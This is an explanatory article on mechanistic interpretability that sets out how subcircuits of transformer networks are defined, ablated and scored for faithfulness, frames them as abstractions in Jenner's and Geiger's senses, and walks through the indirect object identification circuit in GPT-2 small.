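# Subcircuits as abstractions of a neural network: what they predict and what they throw away

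## The network as a graph and the subcircuit as a part of it

A subcircuit, which many papers just call a "circuit", is a small part of a neural network that researchers keep, discarding the rest, to explain one of the network's behaviours. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good. The result is a long calculation that anyone with the weights can run but that is very hard to understand. Researchers who propose a subcircuit hypothesise that most of this calculation can be left out when explaining one behaviour.

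The most studied subcircuit in a language model concerns sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues this with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls the task indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object, while John is the subject. The paper traces most of the behaviour to 26 of the network's attention heads. Understanding this claim requires knowing what the network consists of and what it means to run those 26 heads without the rest.

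### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output is a list of logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token a more probable continuation. (To get probabilities, one exponentiates the logits and divides by their total.)

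Between input and output, the network holds a vector of several hundred numbers for each token position. At first this vector encodes only the token and its position. Each layer then computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer's output reaches later layers through it.

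Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers add vectors to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from every position up to that point, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the value vectors from those positions and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately. The last position in the example holds the token "to", so any information there about Mary or John must have arrived through attention heads.

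Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream as a sum. After the last layer $L$ it is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\big)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vectors, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the combined output of the heads in layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after those heads have added their part. The logits depend on nothing but this sum. That is why it makes sense to ask what a single head put into it, and to swap that contribution for something else.

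### Nodes, edges and the choice of unit

A computational graph represents a network's calculation as nodes and edges. Each node is a part of the network that computes something, and an edge from one node to another means that the first node's output is part of the second node's input. Signals only run forward, so the graph has no loops. In a transformer, each component takes as input the sum of all earlier outputs, so every node has an edge to every later node.

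GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP layer, so it has 144 heads in all. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the network. That total follows if the graph also has one node for the input and one for the logits, and each head receives its queries, keys and values through separate edges. There are then 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the logits. If each head instead received one edge from each earlier node, rather than three, the total would be 11,611.

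The weights don't determine which graph of the network to use. *MechRL* (2026) calls the granularity "a modelling choice", but what a claim about "a part" means depends on it. Wang and colleagues count a head at one token position as a node. Their subcircuit includes 26 heads, or 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but only 1.1% of the (head, position) pairs, because each head is in it only at particular positions.

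A subcircuit can be specified more finely by its edges than by its nodes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that replacing a node's output changes the input of everything downstream, while replacing the signal on one edge changes the input of a single destination. So a subcircuit made up of edges can keep what one head sends to a second and discard what it sends to a third. A still finer division treats each complete path from input to output as a unit, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

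The components can also be divided into smaller nodes, such as single neurons inside an MLP layer or learned features, which are patterns of activity that a separately trained model extracts from the network and that often match a recognisable concept. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. About 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. But a claim that a behaviour needs only a few parts is meaningless unless it specifies which parts, because the size of a subcircuit depends heavily on the choice of unit. In this study, subcircuits that used the neurons' activations inside the MLP layer were about a hundred times smaller than subcircuits that used the coordinates of the layer's output.

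Whole heads remain the usual choice of unit for the indirect object task, but it isn't obvious that they are the right one. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial data for which the correct calculation splits into several independent pieces. The heads need not match those pieces, because training constrains only their total contribution. If a head is hard to interpret, the reason may therefore be that the network has been divided into the wrong units. This result comes from a controlled toy setting, and it is still unknown how often the problem arises in GPT-2 small.

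### Stating the behaviour

A subcircuit explains one behaviour, which researchers define in practice by choosing a task distribution, meaning a set of prompts and how often each one occurs. Wang and colleagues generate theirs by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The sentence about Mary and John is one example. The distribution contains no poetry or computer code, so the subcircuit isn't meant to explain how GPT-2 small handles them. It is meant to explain the behaviour across the whole distribution, and Barez and colleagues distinguish this sort of work from work that traces how a network arrived at its answer to a single prompt.

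The next step is to choose a number that measures the behaviour. For the indirect object task this is usually the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a shared additive constant, so a logit difference of $d$ means the network gives the right name $e^d$ times the probability of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the network gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

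However, the average probability of the right name was only 49%. Roughly half of the probability lay on words that were neither name, and the logit difference doesn't measure this. It stays the same when the logits of both names rise by the same amount, so a subcircuit could match the network's logit difference exactly without predicting that a name comes next.

### Running a subcircuit by itself

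Given a graph and a task, a subcircuit is a subset of the nodes or edges that still connects the input to the logits. This subset doesn't compute anything yet. As Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, each node is a function that needs a full set of inputs, so if an incoming edge is removed, some other value has to replace the input it carried.

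The remedy is ablation, which replaces the signal from each discarded part with a stand-in value that carries no information about the current prompt. The stand-in may be zero, the part's average signal over many prompts, or its signal on one altered prompt. Miller and colleagues write the general operation as $M(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a}))$ for every $a \notin C$. This means running the network $M$ on the prompt $x$ while forcing every internal signal $a$ outside the subcircuit $C$ to its stand-in $\tilde{a}$.

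Hanna and colleagues' procedure shows the mechanics. They change the second "John" to a third name, say "Sally", after which Mary and John are about equally likely to get the drink. They run the network on this altered sentence and store every node's output, $z'_u$. Then they run it on the original sentence, and as the calculation moves forward they set the input of each node $v$ to

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u$$

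where $i_e$ is 1 if the edge $e$ from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the subcircuit and 0 if it doesn't. With every edge kept, this is an ordinary run on the original sentence. With none kept, it is a run on the altered one. At the end they read off the logits as usual.

The $z_u$ in the formula is node $u$'s output during this patched run, when some of its own inputs may already be stand-ins, rather than a value recorded from an undisturbed run. The patched run therefore tests whether the kept parts can compute the answer from what the kept edges carry.

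### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely the subcircuit, run in this way, matches the whole network on the task distribution. Wang and colleagues measure it as the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$, where $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the whole network and $F(C)$ is that of the subcircuit. A smaller gap means a more faithful subcircuit. For the indirect object subcircuit, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the whole network's average logit difference of 3.56, so the subcircuit alone kept 87% of that difference.

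A gap of 0.46 logits can't be compared with a gap in some other task that uses other units, and for this reason many papers rescale. Let $b$ be the whole network's score, $b'$ the score with everything ablated, and $m$ the subcircuit's score. Hanna and colleagues compute

$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

which is 1 for the whole network and 0 for the fully ablated one. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses the same formula for the indirect object task, tracking how the score climbs as more edges go back in.

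The rescaled score and the plain percentage agree when $b'$ is near zero, as it is when the altered sentence favours neither name. Otherwise they can differ widely. In subject–verb agreement, for example, the altered prompt ("The key on the cabinet" for "The keys on the cabinet") reverses the right answer. If the whole network scores +3 and the fully ablated one −3, a subcircuit with no preference between "are" and "is" scores 0. Its plain percentage is 0%, but its rescaled score is 0.5.

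Scores can also pass 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) examines garden-path sentences, which invite a wrong first reading. The subcircuit for one type of sentence scored 0.20, so it recovered a fifth of the network's logit difference. For another type the score was 3.48, which is a worse prediction of the network's behavior than 0.20 because it is further from 1, the score for a perfect match. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) explains that scores can pass 1 because some heads make the right answer less likely, and a subcircuit that leaves them out overshoots the network's logit difference.

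Measured faithfulness also depends on how the results are averaged. Wang and colleagues average the logit differences first and then divide. Miller and colleagues instead calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, and got substantially higher figures for the same subcircuit. They also found a wide spread between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) claims that a subcircuit faithful on a distribution is faithful to the same tolerance on any subset of its prompts. That would be true if the match held for each prompt, but a good average doesn't guarantee it, because prompts that overshoot can cancel prompts that fall short.

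Some researchers instead compare the full probability distributions over the next token using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. As with the gap, a lower KL divergence means a more faithful subcircuit.

### Most subcircuits predict almost nothing

In *Research agenda*, the alignment researcher Erik Jenner (2023) treats keeping a subcircuit as a way of throwing away information about the rest of the computational graph. For many subcircuits, he writes, that would leave "basically no predictive power". The indirect object subcircuit interests him because it still lets someone who knows nothing about the discarded part make some predictions about the network's behaviour, which makes it a good abstraction in his sense.

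Later experiments support the first half of his remark. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares subcircuits for the concept of animacy with random sets of the same number of edges in four models, including GPT-2. At the size where the discovered subcircuit first reached 85% faithfulness, it was between 85.6 and 93.5 percentage points more faithful than the random sets, whose faithfulness was therefore near zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 subcircuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size. Every subcircuit ranked above all 100 of its random sets.

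These results are lopsided, but a random subcircuit is easy to beat. Hanna and colleagues aim for subcircuits with 1–2% of a network's edges. In GPT-2 small, 157 edges lead into the logits, and a random draw of 1% keeps one or two of them on average. Nearly everything that reaches the output is then a stand-in, whatever happens further upstream, so almost any deliberate choice of edges should do better. Shi and colleagues tested the indirect object subcircuit and five others. They found that the ones discovered in trained transformers were far from random but still fell short of the ideal. Beating a random draw shows that a subcircuit has some predictive power, but not which predictions a person could safely make from it.

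## What makes a subcircuit an abstraction

Anyone who proposes a subcircuit must first decide what it should predict. The same 26 heads in GPT-2 small might be used to predict which of two names gets the higher logit, how much higher it is, or the logits for the entire vocabulary. A subcircuit can predict one of these well and another badly, so whether it counts as an abstraction depends on what someone wants to learn from it. Most attempts to make this precise use a version of the same diagram.

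### Jenner's commuting square

In *Research agenda*, Jenner describes a computation as a set $M$ of memory states and a function $f: M \to M$ that carries out one step. The description also includes ways to encode inputs as states and decode states into outputs, and a test for whether the computation has finished. For a neural network, the state could be the current layer number and every signal computed so far, and one step would run the next layer.

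An abstraction is a map $\alpha: M \to A$ from full states to abstract states. Each full state determines its abstract state, so the abstract state can't hold more information than the full one and usually holds less. That alone would admit maps that have nothing to do with how the computation runs. Jenner therefore also requires a function $g: A \to A$ that carries out the step on abstract states, so that

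$$\alpha(f(m)) = g(\alpha(m)) \quad \text{for every } m \in M$$

We can draw this as a square, with $f$ along the top, $g$ along the bottom and $\alpha$ down both sides. The square "commutes" if running a step with $f$ and then abstracting with $\alpha$ gives the same result as abstracting first and then running the abstract step $g$.

Suppose a program repeatedly adds 3 to a whole number, and $\alpha$ maps each number to "odd" or "even". Adding 3 turns odd into even and even into odd, so $g$ swaps the two and the square commutes. Now suppose $\alpha$ instead maps each number to "above 10" or "not above 10". The program goes from 5 to 8 and from 9 to 12. The numbers 5 and 9 have the same abstract state, but 8 and 12 have different ones, so no function $g$ makes the square commute.

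For a subcircuit, $\alpha$ keeps some of the signals and drops the others. For the square to commute exactly, the dropped signals must never affect the kept ones. In a transformer they nearly always do, because every node feeds every later one. The indirect object subcircuit is therefore what Jenner calls a leaky abstraction, as he expects most abstractions to be in practice. He thinks a full theory would need a probability distribution over inputs or states, and a $g$ that returns probabilities for the next abstract state instead of a single state. The task distribution provides the first. Ablation is a cruder substitute for a probabilistic $g$, since it replaces each dropped signal with a single value instead of accounting for the range of values it might have had.

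An abstraction can be useless even if its square commutes exactly. If $\alpha$ keeps everything, then $g$ is $f$, and the abstraction simplifies nothing. The square also commutes when $A$ contains a single state, but then the abstraction predicts nothing. The formal definition of a circuit in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) has a similar problem, because a trivial causal model meets it, so a circuit with any chosen number of components always exists.

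Jenner rules out the two extremes with two more demands. The abstraction should be minimal under some measure of size or complexity, and it should help to predict specific aspects of the output that someone cares about. He admits that much of the difficulty hides in how vague these demands are. (He later added that a unique smallest abstraction does exist, although insisting on exact consistency may often make it the full computation.)

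An abstraction can also meet all of these conditions without making anything simpler. Let $\alpha(m)$ be the final answer the computation will reach from state $m$. Running one step doesn't change that answer, so $g$ can leave the abstract state unchanged, and the square commutes. The abstract state is tiny and predicts the output perfectly, but finding it requires running the whole computation. Jenner acknowledges that he may need further criteria to get abstractions that reflect a computation's internal structure. Subcircuits avoid this particular problem because their map only drops signals, so the kept parts still have to compute the output.

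### Lost behaviour and lost implementation

An abstraction can drop detail about input-output behaviour, as when someone only cares about the five most significant digits of a result. It can also drop detail about the implementation. For example, pseudocode that contains the line "sort this list" specifies what the program outputs but not which sorting method it uses.

Jenner points out that an abstraction can't discard information about behaviour while keeping all the information about implementation, because the exact implementation determines the behaviour. The reverse is possible, as the pseudocode shows.

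Extracting a subcircuit discards most of the network, which loses both the details of how the discarded part works and the network's behaviour on most inputs. The kept attention heads still have their exact weights. If a researcher then describes those heads in words, for example as "heads that copy a name", the description leaves out more of the implementation and explains the output only approximately.

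Jenner's earlier post *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* compares this way of simplifying a network with another. Mathematicians can make a set smaller by taking a subset, which leaves some elements out, or a quotient, which lumps together elements that count as equivalent. A chapter is a subset of a book's text, with every word of one part and nothing from the rest. A summary is more like a quotient, because it covers the whole plot but doesn't give the exact wording.

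Suppose the network computes a function $F: X \to Y$. A subset explanation describes $F$ on a smaller set of inputs $X' \subset X$, ideally in full detail. A quotient explanation describes $q \circ F$, where $q$ groups similar outputs together, so it covers every input but predicts only some properties of each output. Jenner calls the indirect object work a typical subset explanation. As an example of a quotient explanation, he gives the general account that early layers of image networks detect simple features such as curves and later layers combine them into more complicated ones. This account applies to any image, but it doesn't predict exactly what the network will output for a particular image.

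He calls the link between parts of the network and subsets of its inputs a vague intuition, and the distinction between subsets and quotients blurs in places. Researchers have reverse-engineered a small network that does modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Their explanation covers nearly everything the network does, so one can call it either a very large subset or a very fine-grained quotient.

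A reader's comment on *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* reverses the analogy. The commenter sees a small part of a network as more like a quotient of the inputs, because it acts as a simple filter that can apply to many different stimuli. They see a broad, high-level model of the network as more like a subset, because such models only work within some domain.

The post and the comment don't really conflict, because Jenner describes on which inputs an explanation predicts the network's output, and the commenter describes what one part responds to. A head that copies names might do so in many sentences that have nothing to do with stores or drinks, even though the subcircuit containing it explains only one kind of sentence.

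The indirect object subcircuit is both a subset, because the sentence templates restrict its inputs, and a quotient, because the logit difference coarsens its output. A researcher has to state both choices, because readers can't infer either from the list of heads.

### A causal model with a switch

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds these choices into a formal claim using causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, a function that determines the variable's value from the values of others. An intervention overrides a mechanism, for instance by holding its variable constant. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its signals, and ablation is an intervention on it.

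A high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ is an exact abstraction of a low-level model $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every intervention $i$ under consideration,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the low-level model after the intervention, $\mathrm{Solve}$ computes the values of all the variables, $\tau$ translates low-level values into high-level ones, and $\omega$ translates the interventions. This is Jenner's square with interventions in place of time steps.

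To represent a subcircuit, Geiger and colleagues need a high-level model with just three variables. $X$ is the input. $Z$ is a switch, which is 0 when the network runs normally and 1 when a researcher has cut every connection outside the subcircuit and put ablation values in their place. $Y$ is the output, with the mechanism

$$Y = \begin{cases} \text{the network's output on } x & \text{if } z = 0 \\ \mathcal{B}(x) & \text{if } z = 1 \text{ and } x \text{ is in the domain of } \mathcal{B} \\ \bot & \text{if } z = 1 \text{ and } x \text{ is outside it} \end{cases}$$

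$\mathcal{B}$ is the behaviour, written as a function from a domain of inputs to outputs, and $\bot$ means "undefined". For the indirect object task, the domain would be the sentences that the templates can produce.

This model is an exact abstraction of the network if and only if the subcircuit preserves $\mathcal{B}$. It therefore certifies that the kept connections are enough for the behaviour when these particular ablation values replace the rest. It certifies very little else. The model makes no claim about inputs outside the domain. It also has no variable for anything between input and output, so two subcircuits that reach the same answers by different routes have the same three-variable description. Geiger and colleagues make a related point about experiments that erase a concept from a network's signals: these can show whether the network uses the concept, but they don't describe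 how. (The same three variables also cover causal scrubbing, a test that replaces signals inside the subcircuit as well.)

The certificate doesn't limit the subcircuit's size either. A researcher could cut one connection that the behaviour doesn't need, keep thousands of others, and still pass. Jenner's requirement that an abstraction be small has to be added separately.

Real subcircuits don't match exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version. It takes a measure of how similar two results are, a probability distribution over interventions (which can include the choice of input), and a statistic that combines the comparisons into one number. Comparing average logit differences and averaging the KL divergence are two ways to make these choices.

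The choice of statistic matters because an average can hide large errors. One of their examples is a simplified model of addition that can handle only multiples of ten, so both numbers are rounded down to the nearest ten before being added. The result is 10 less than the true sum rounded down to the nearest ten whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. The two match for the other 55 pairs, so the average error is 4.5. An earlier definition by Beckers and colleagues uses the maximum distance instead, which here would be 10. The maximum is the better choice when even an occasional large error is unacceptable.

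Discarding a node is different from marginalising it, which is the theory's term for ignoring a variable. Marginalisation removes the variable and links its inputs directly to whatever used its output. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Its hidden nodes compute $y_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, $y_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ and $y_3 = x_1 + x_2$, and its output is half their sum. Marginalising $y_3$ changes the output's mechanism to $\tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + x_1 + x_2)$. The output node now computes $x_1 + x_2$ itself, so the answer is still exact.

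A subcircuit discards the contributions of the nodes it leaves out. For example, ablating $y_3$ to a constant $c$ leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}(|x_1 - x_2| + c)$, which gives the same output for 5 and 3 as for 9 and 7, although the right answers are 5 and 9.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) places subcircuits on a scale between the full network and a model with only an input node and an output node, which records the task's input-output pairs. The subcircuits of interest are smaller models of the network that still implement the task. The paper's rules for shrinking a graph so that it stays consistent under interventions also show why most subcircuits are leaky abstractions. The rules allow deleting a node and connecting its parents to its children only if the node doesn't feed two different nodes. In a transformer, a discarded head typically feeds many later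 heads, including several kept ones, so removing it breaks this rule.

A subcircuit between those two ends can support predictions that the two-node model can't, such as the effect of changing a signal inside the subcircuit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests such predictions on the indirect object task, using a network given extra training to concentrate the behaviour in fewer connections. Intervening on the resulting subcircuit flipped the answer as predicted in 93% of pairs, compared with 3% for a random set of the same size. The figure for the unmodified model was 64.5%, so much of the success seems to come from the extra training. The three-variable model can't represent this result, because its only switch cuts all the discarded connections together.

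### Why copy the internal structure?

Jenner asks why anyone should want an abstraction of the network's internals at all. He accepts that a simple Python program would be extremely useful if its outputs were guaranteed to closely match the network's, even if it used a completely different algorithm. People ultimately care about behaviour, and the program would predict it.

Jenner hypothesises that the most tractable way to get robust approximations of a complicated computation's behaviour is to approximate its internal structure. One could train a simpler model from scratch to imitate the network on a narrow distribution of inputs, but nothing guarantees that the imitation will generalise to other inputs in the way the network does.

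He doesn't claim much evidence for this, only that it seems plausible and holds in some examples. He also makes a related conjecture that if there is a short proof that two circuits compute the same function, the proof essentially works by showing that they have a very similar structure. He wouldn't be surprised if any reasonable formal version of this conjecture were false.

LIME, a popular method for explaining black-box models, is an example of the alternative. It fits a simple model to the network's outputs on inputs close to the one under study. Two networks that behave identically get the same explanation even if they differ internally, which LIME's creators present as an advantage. Geiger and colleagues object that such an explanation gives no meaningful information about the causal structure between input and output. If Jenner is right, it also poorly predicts what the network will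 do on inputs far from those LIME used.

However, "copying the internal structure" means nothing unless we restrict the maps that translate a network's states into an algorithm's states. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that these maps can be highly entangled. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a theorem from that paper in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. If the translation may first recombine the network's signals in any reversible way, then under fairly mild assumptions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The assumptions are roughly that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm and that its layers lose almost no information.

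In their example, the input is two pairs of objects, and the task is to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. A stepwise circuit checks each pair for a match and compares the results. Another circuit computes the answer directly from all four objects. It also checks whether the first pair matches, but never uses the result. No single signal in this direct circuit represents whether the second pair matches, but we can work that out by comparing the unused result with the final answer. Under the permissive definition, the direct circuit therefore implements the stepwise algorithm.

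Ablation distinguishes the two circuits. Holding the first pair's result constant makes the stepwise circuit wrong half the time if all inputs are equally likely, but it changes none of the direct circuit's answers. This is a good reason to prefer subcircuits over unrestricted translations, because a map that can only keep or drop existing signals can't add a step that the network doesn't use.

But networks often spread one concept over many neurons, and a map that can only select neurons may miss it. In a trained network that solved the pairs task, researchers couldn't match groups of neurons to the steps of the algorithm until they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer.

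Geiger, Harding and Icard think that a permissive translation may be good enough for explaining one precisely specified behaviour. It is not good enough for predicting what happens on new inputs. Suppose a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by the stepwise method. We would expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too, because the same steps can be applied to arrows. This inference only works if the steps belong to the way the system actually processes its inputs, and not just to a contrived translation of it. That gives some support to Jenner's hypothesis, at least for predictions about inputs that nobody has checked yet.

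### A toy network and its margin

Whether a subcircuit is good depends on what it is used to predict, as a small invented network illustrates. The network has two independent signals, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It outputs $y = 2a + b$ and decides "yes" if $y$ is above 1.5. One subcircuit keeps $a$ and replaces $b$ with its mean, 0.5. The other keeps $b$ and replaces $a$ with its mean, also 0.5.

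| $a$ | $b$ | Full network | Keeping only $a$ | Keeping only $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, no | 0.5, no | 1, no |
| 0 | 1 | 1, no | 0.5, no | 2, yes |
| 1 | 0 | 2, yes | 2.5, yes | 1, no |
| 1 | 1 | 3, yes | 2.5, yes | 2, yes |

Keeping $a$ gets all four decisions right, but every value of $y$ is off by 0.5. Keeping $b$ gets two decisions right, which is no better than chance.

$a$ alone doesn't determine $y$, since $y$ can be 0 or 1 when $a = 0$. But $a$ does determine the decision, which is "yes" exactly when $a = 1$. So Jenner's square commutes if the abstract output is the decision, but not if it is $y$.

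An average score can hide this difference. A counterpart to the logit difference is the output's distance from 1.5, counted as positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side. Its average is 1 for the full network, 1 when only $a$ remains, 0 when only $b$ remains, and 0 when stand-ins replace both. After rescaling, keeping only $a$ has a perfect faithfulness of 1, while keeping only $b$ has a faithfulness of 0, the same as keeping nothing. With only $a$, $y$ is never right, but its errors cancel in the average.

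What protects the decisions when $b$ goes is that replacing it changes $y$ too little to carry it across the threshold. Write $y_C$ for the subcircuit's output and $t$ for the threshold. The network and the subcircuit must make the same decision if

$$|y - y_C| < |y_C - t|$$

The left side is the change caused by the replacement, and the right side is the subcircuit's margin. When only $a$ remains, the change is always 0.5 and the margin is always 1, so all four decisions are safe. When only $b$ remains, the change is 1 and the margin is 0.5, so the condition fails, and two decisions flip. The other two survive because the full network's output is on the same side of the threshold as the subcircuit's, but further from it. So the condition is sufficient for a decision to survive, but not necessary.

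The full network's margin, $|y - t|$, also gives a valid test, but here it would fail to certify two of the four decisions that keeping $a$ gets right, because the change exactly equals the margin. The subcircuit's own margin is also more practical, since a person can calculate it without knowing the discarded part, though the size of the change still has to come from elsewhere.

Now suppose $b$ can also be 2. With $a = 0$ and $b = 2$, the network outputs 2 and decides "yes", while the subcircuit that keeps $a$ still outputs 0.5 and decides "no". The change has grown to 1.5, but the margin is still 1. Updating the stand-in doesn't help. If 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, the mean of $b$ is 1, so the subcircuit outputs 1 at $a = 0$ and still decides "no". The kept signal works as before, so someone who studied only the subcircuit would see no sign of the problem.

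Guaranteeing a decision therefore requires knowing the largest change that the discarded part can cause on the inputs in question. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the relevant set of signals, the "partial reachable activation space", as every combination of values that the discarded part takes as the input ranges over a stated domain. In the toy network, this set grows from {0, 1} to {0, 1, 2}. In a transformer, the set is very large and the signals pass through many more layers before they affect the output, so the largest change is much harder to bound.

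The same inequality applies to the indirect object task, where the quantity is the logit difference and the threshold is zero. The subcircuit's average logit difference, 3.10, is far larger than the gap of 0.46, but the inequality has to hold for each prompt. On a prompt where the subcircuit favours Mary by only 0.3, a change of 0.46 towards John would make the full network favour John.

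## The indirect object circuit: what it keeps and what it drops

Wang and colleagues describe a simple three-step rule that solves the indirect object task: find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They claim that GPT-2 small roughly follows this rule, with a different class of attention heads for each step and four other classes that assist or oppose them.

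In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the heads act at three positions: the word after the first "John" (here "went"), the second "John", and the final "to", where the network predicts the next token. Researchers name heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking at each stage for the heads that feed the parts they had already found. Ordinary patching works poorly for this because a change in the logits may come directly from the patched head or through later heads that depend on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, part A affects the output only through part B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also receives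 A's signal and amplifies or cancels it.

Path patching isolates the effect of one head, the sender, on one receiver. The receiver can be the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the final vector that the network converts into logits. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Store every head's output from both runs.
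2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the altered sentence. Hold every other head at its original output, and let the MLP layers and layer normalisation recompute.
3. Record the input that reaches the receiver in this run.
4. Run the original sentence a last time, giving the receiver the recorded input and letting everything after it recompute as usual.

The altered sentence has the same grammar but no repeated name, so it lacks the information the task needs. If the logit difference drops sharply in the last run, the path from sender to receiver matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the effect over more than 200 pairs of sentences. The MLP layers recompute in the second step, so a "direct" path between two heads can pass through MLP layers but not through other heads.

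### From the logits back to the repeated name

When Wang and colleagues patched each head's direct path to the logits, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while patching heads 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

They call the first three heads "name mover heads" because these heads seem to copy whichever name they attend to. On average, the heads put 0.59 of their attention on Mary. The more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. These measurements come from the task's sentences, so Wang and colleagues also computed a "copy score" from the heads' weights. They took the network's vector for a name after the first MLP layer and calculated what each head would add to the stream if it attended only to that name. The copy score is how often the name is among the five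 tokens with the highest resulting logits. It was above 95% for all three heads and below 20% for an average head.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues call negative name mover heads, also attend to names but lower the logits of those names. With the sign of their output flipped, their copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

The name movers could copy John as easily as Mary, so other heads must direct their attention to Mary. Wang and colleagues looked for these heads by patching paths into the name movers' queries. They didn't study the keys because Mary's name comes early in the sentence, where its key is unlikely to hold much information about the task. They identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four paths together made the name movers attend more to the first John and less to Mary. These four are called S-inhibition heads, where S stands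 for the subject, John. At the final "to", they put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second John.

What they pass on could be "avoid the name John" (a token signal) or "avoid the place where John first appeared" (a position signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences and patched them into the original run. Replacing both names with random ones, in the same places, keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. Swapping Mary and the first John keeps the token signal but inverts the position signal. Combinations of such changes gave six conditions, and a simple sum describes the resulting logit differences well:

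$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an irrelevant one and −1 for an inverted one. The formula's predictions differ from the six measured values by about 0.3 on average. The position signal matters more than the token signal. Inverting the position signal alone made the network prefer John, with a logit difference of −0.99, while inverting the token signal alone left it preferring Mary, with a difference of 1.77.

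The meaning of "position" here is less clear. Adding a longer prefix to the sentence barely changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56), so the signal doesn't depend on how far John is from the start. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to encode mostly the distance between the two Johns. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) later found that it depends on whether the repeated name comes before or after "and". All 15 templates join the two names with "and", so swapping the names changes both the distance between the Johns and which side of "and" the repeated name is on. Wang and colleagues therefore couldn't distinguish between the two explanations with their original experiments.

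The S-inhibition heads attend to the second John but pass on the position of the first, so other heads must bring that information to the second John. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four heads that do this. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, the duplicate token heads, attend from the second John to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second John to "went", the word after the first John. They are induction heads, which were known from earlier work to continue repeated patterns by raising the logit of B after "A B … A". They depend on previous token heads, here 2.2 and 4.11, which add information about each word to the position after it. The vector at "went" therefore records that John came just before, and the induction heads can match this to the second John.

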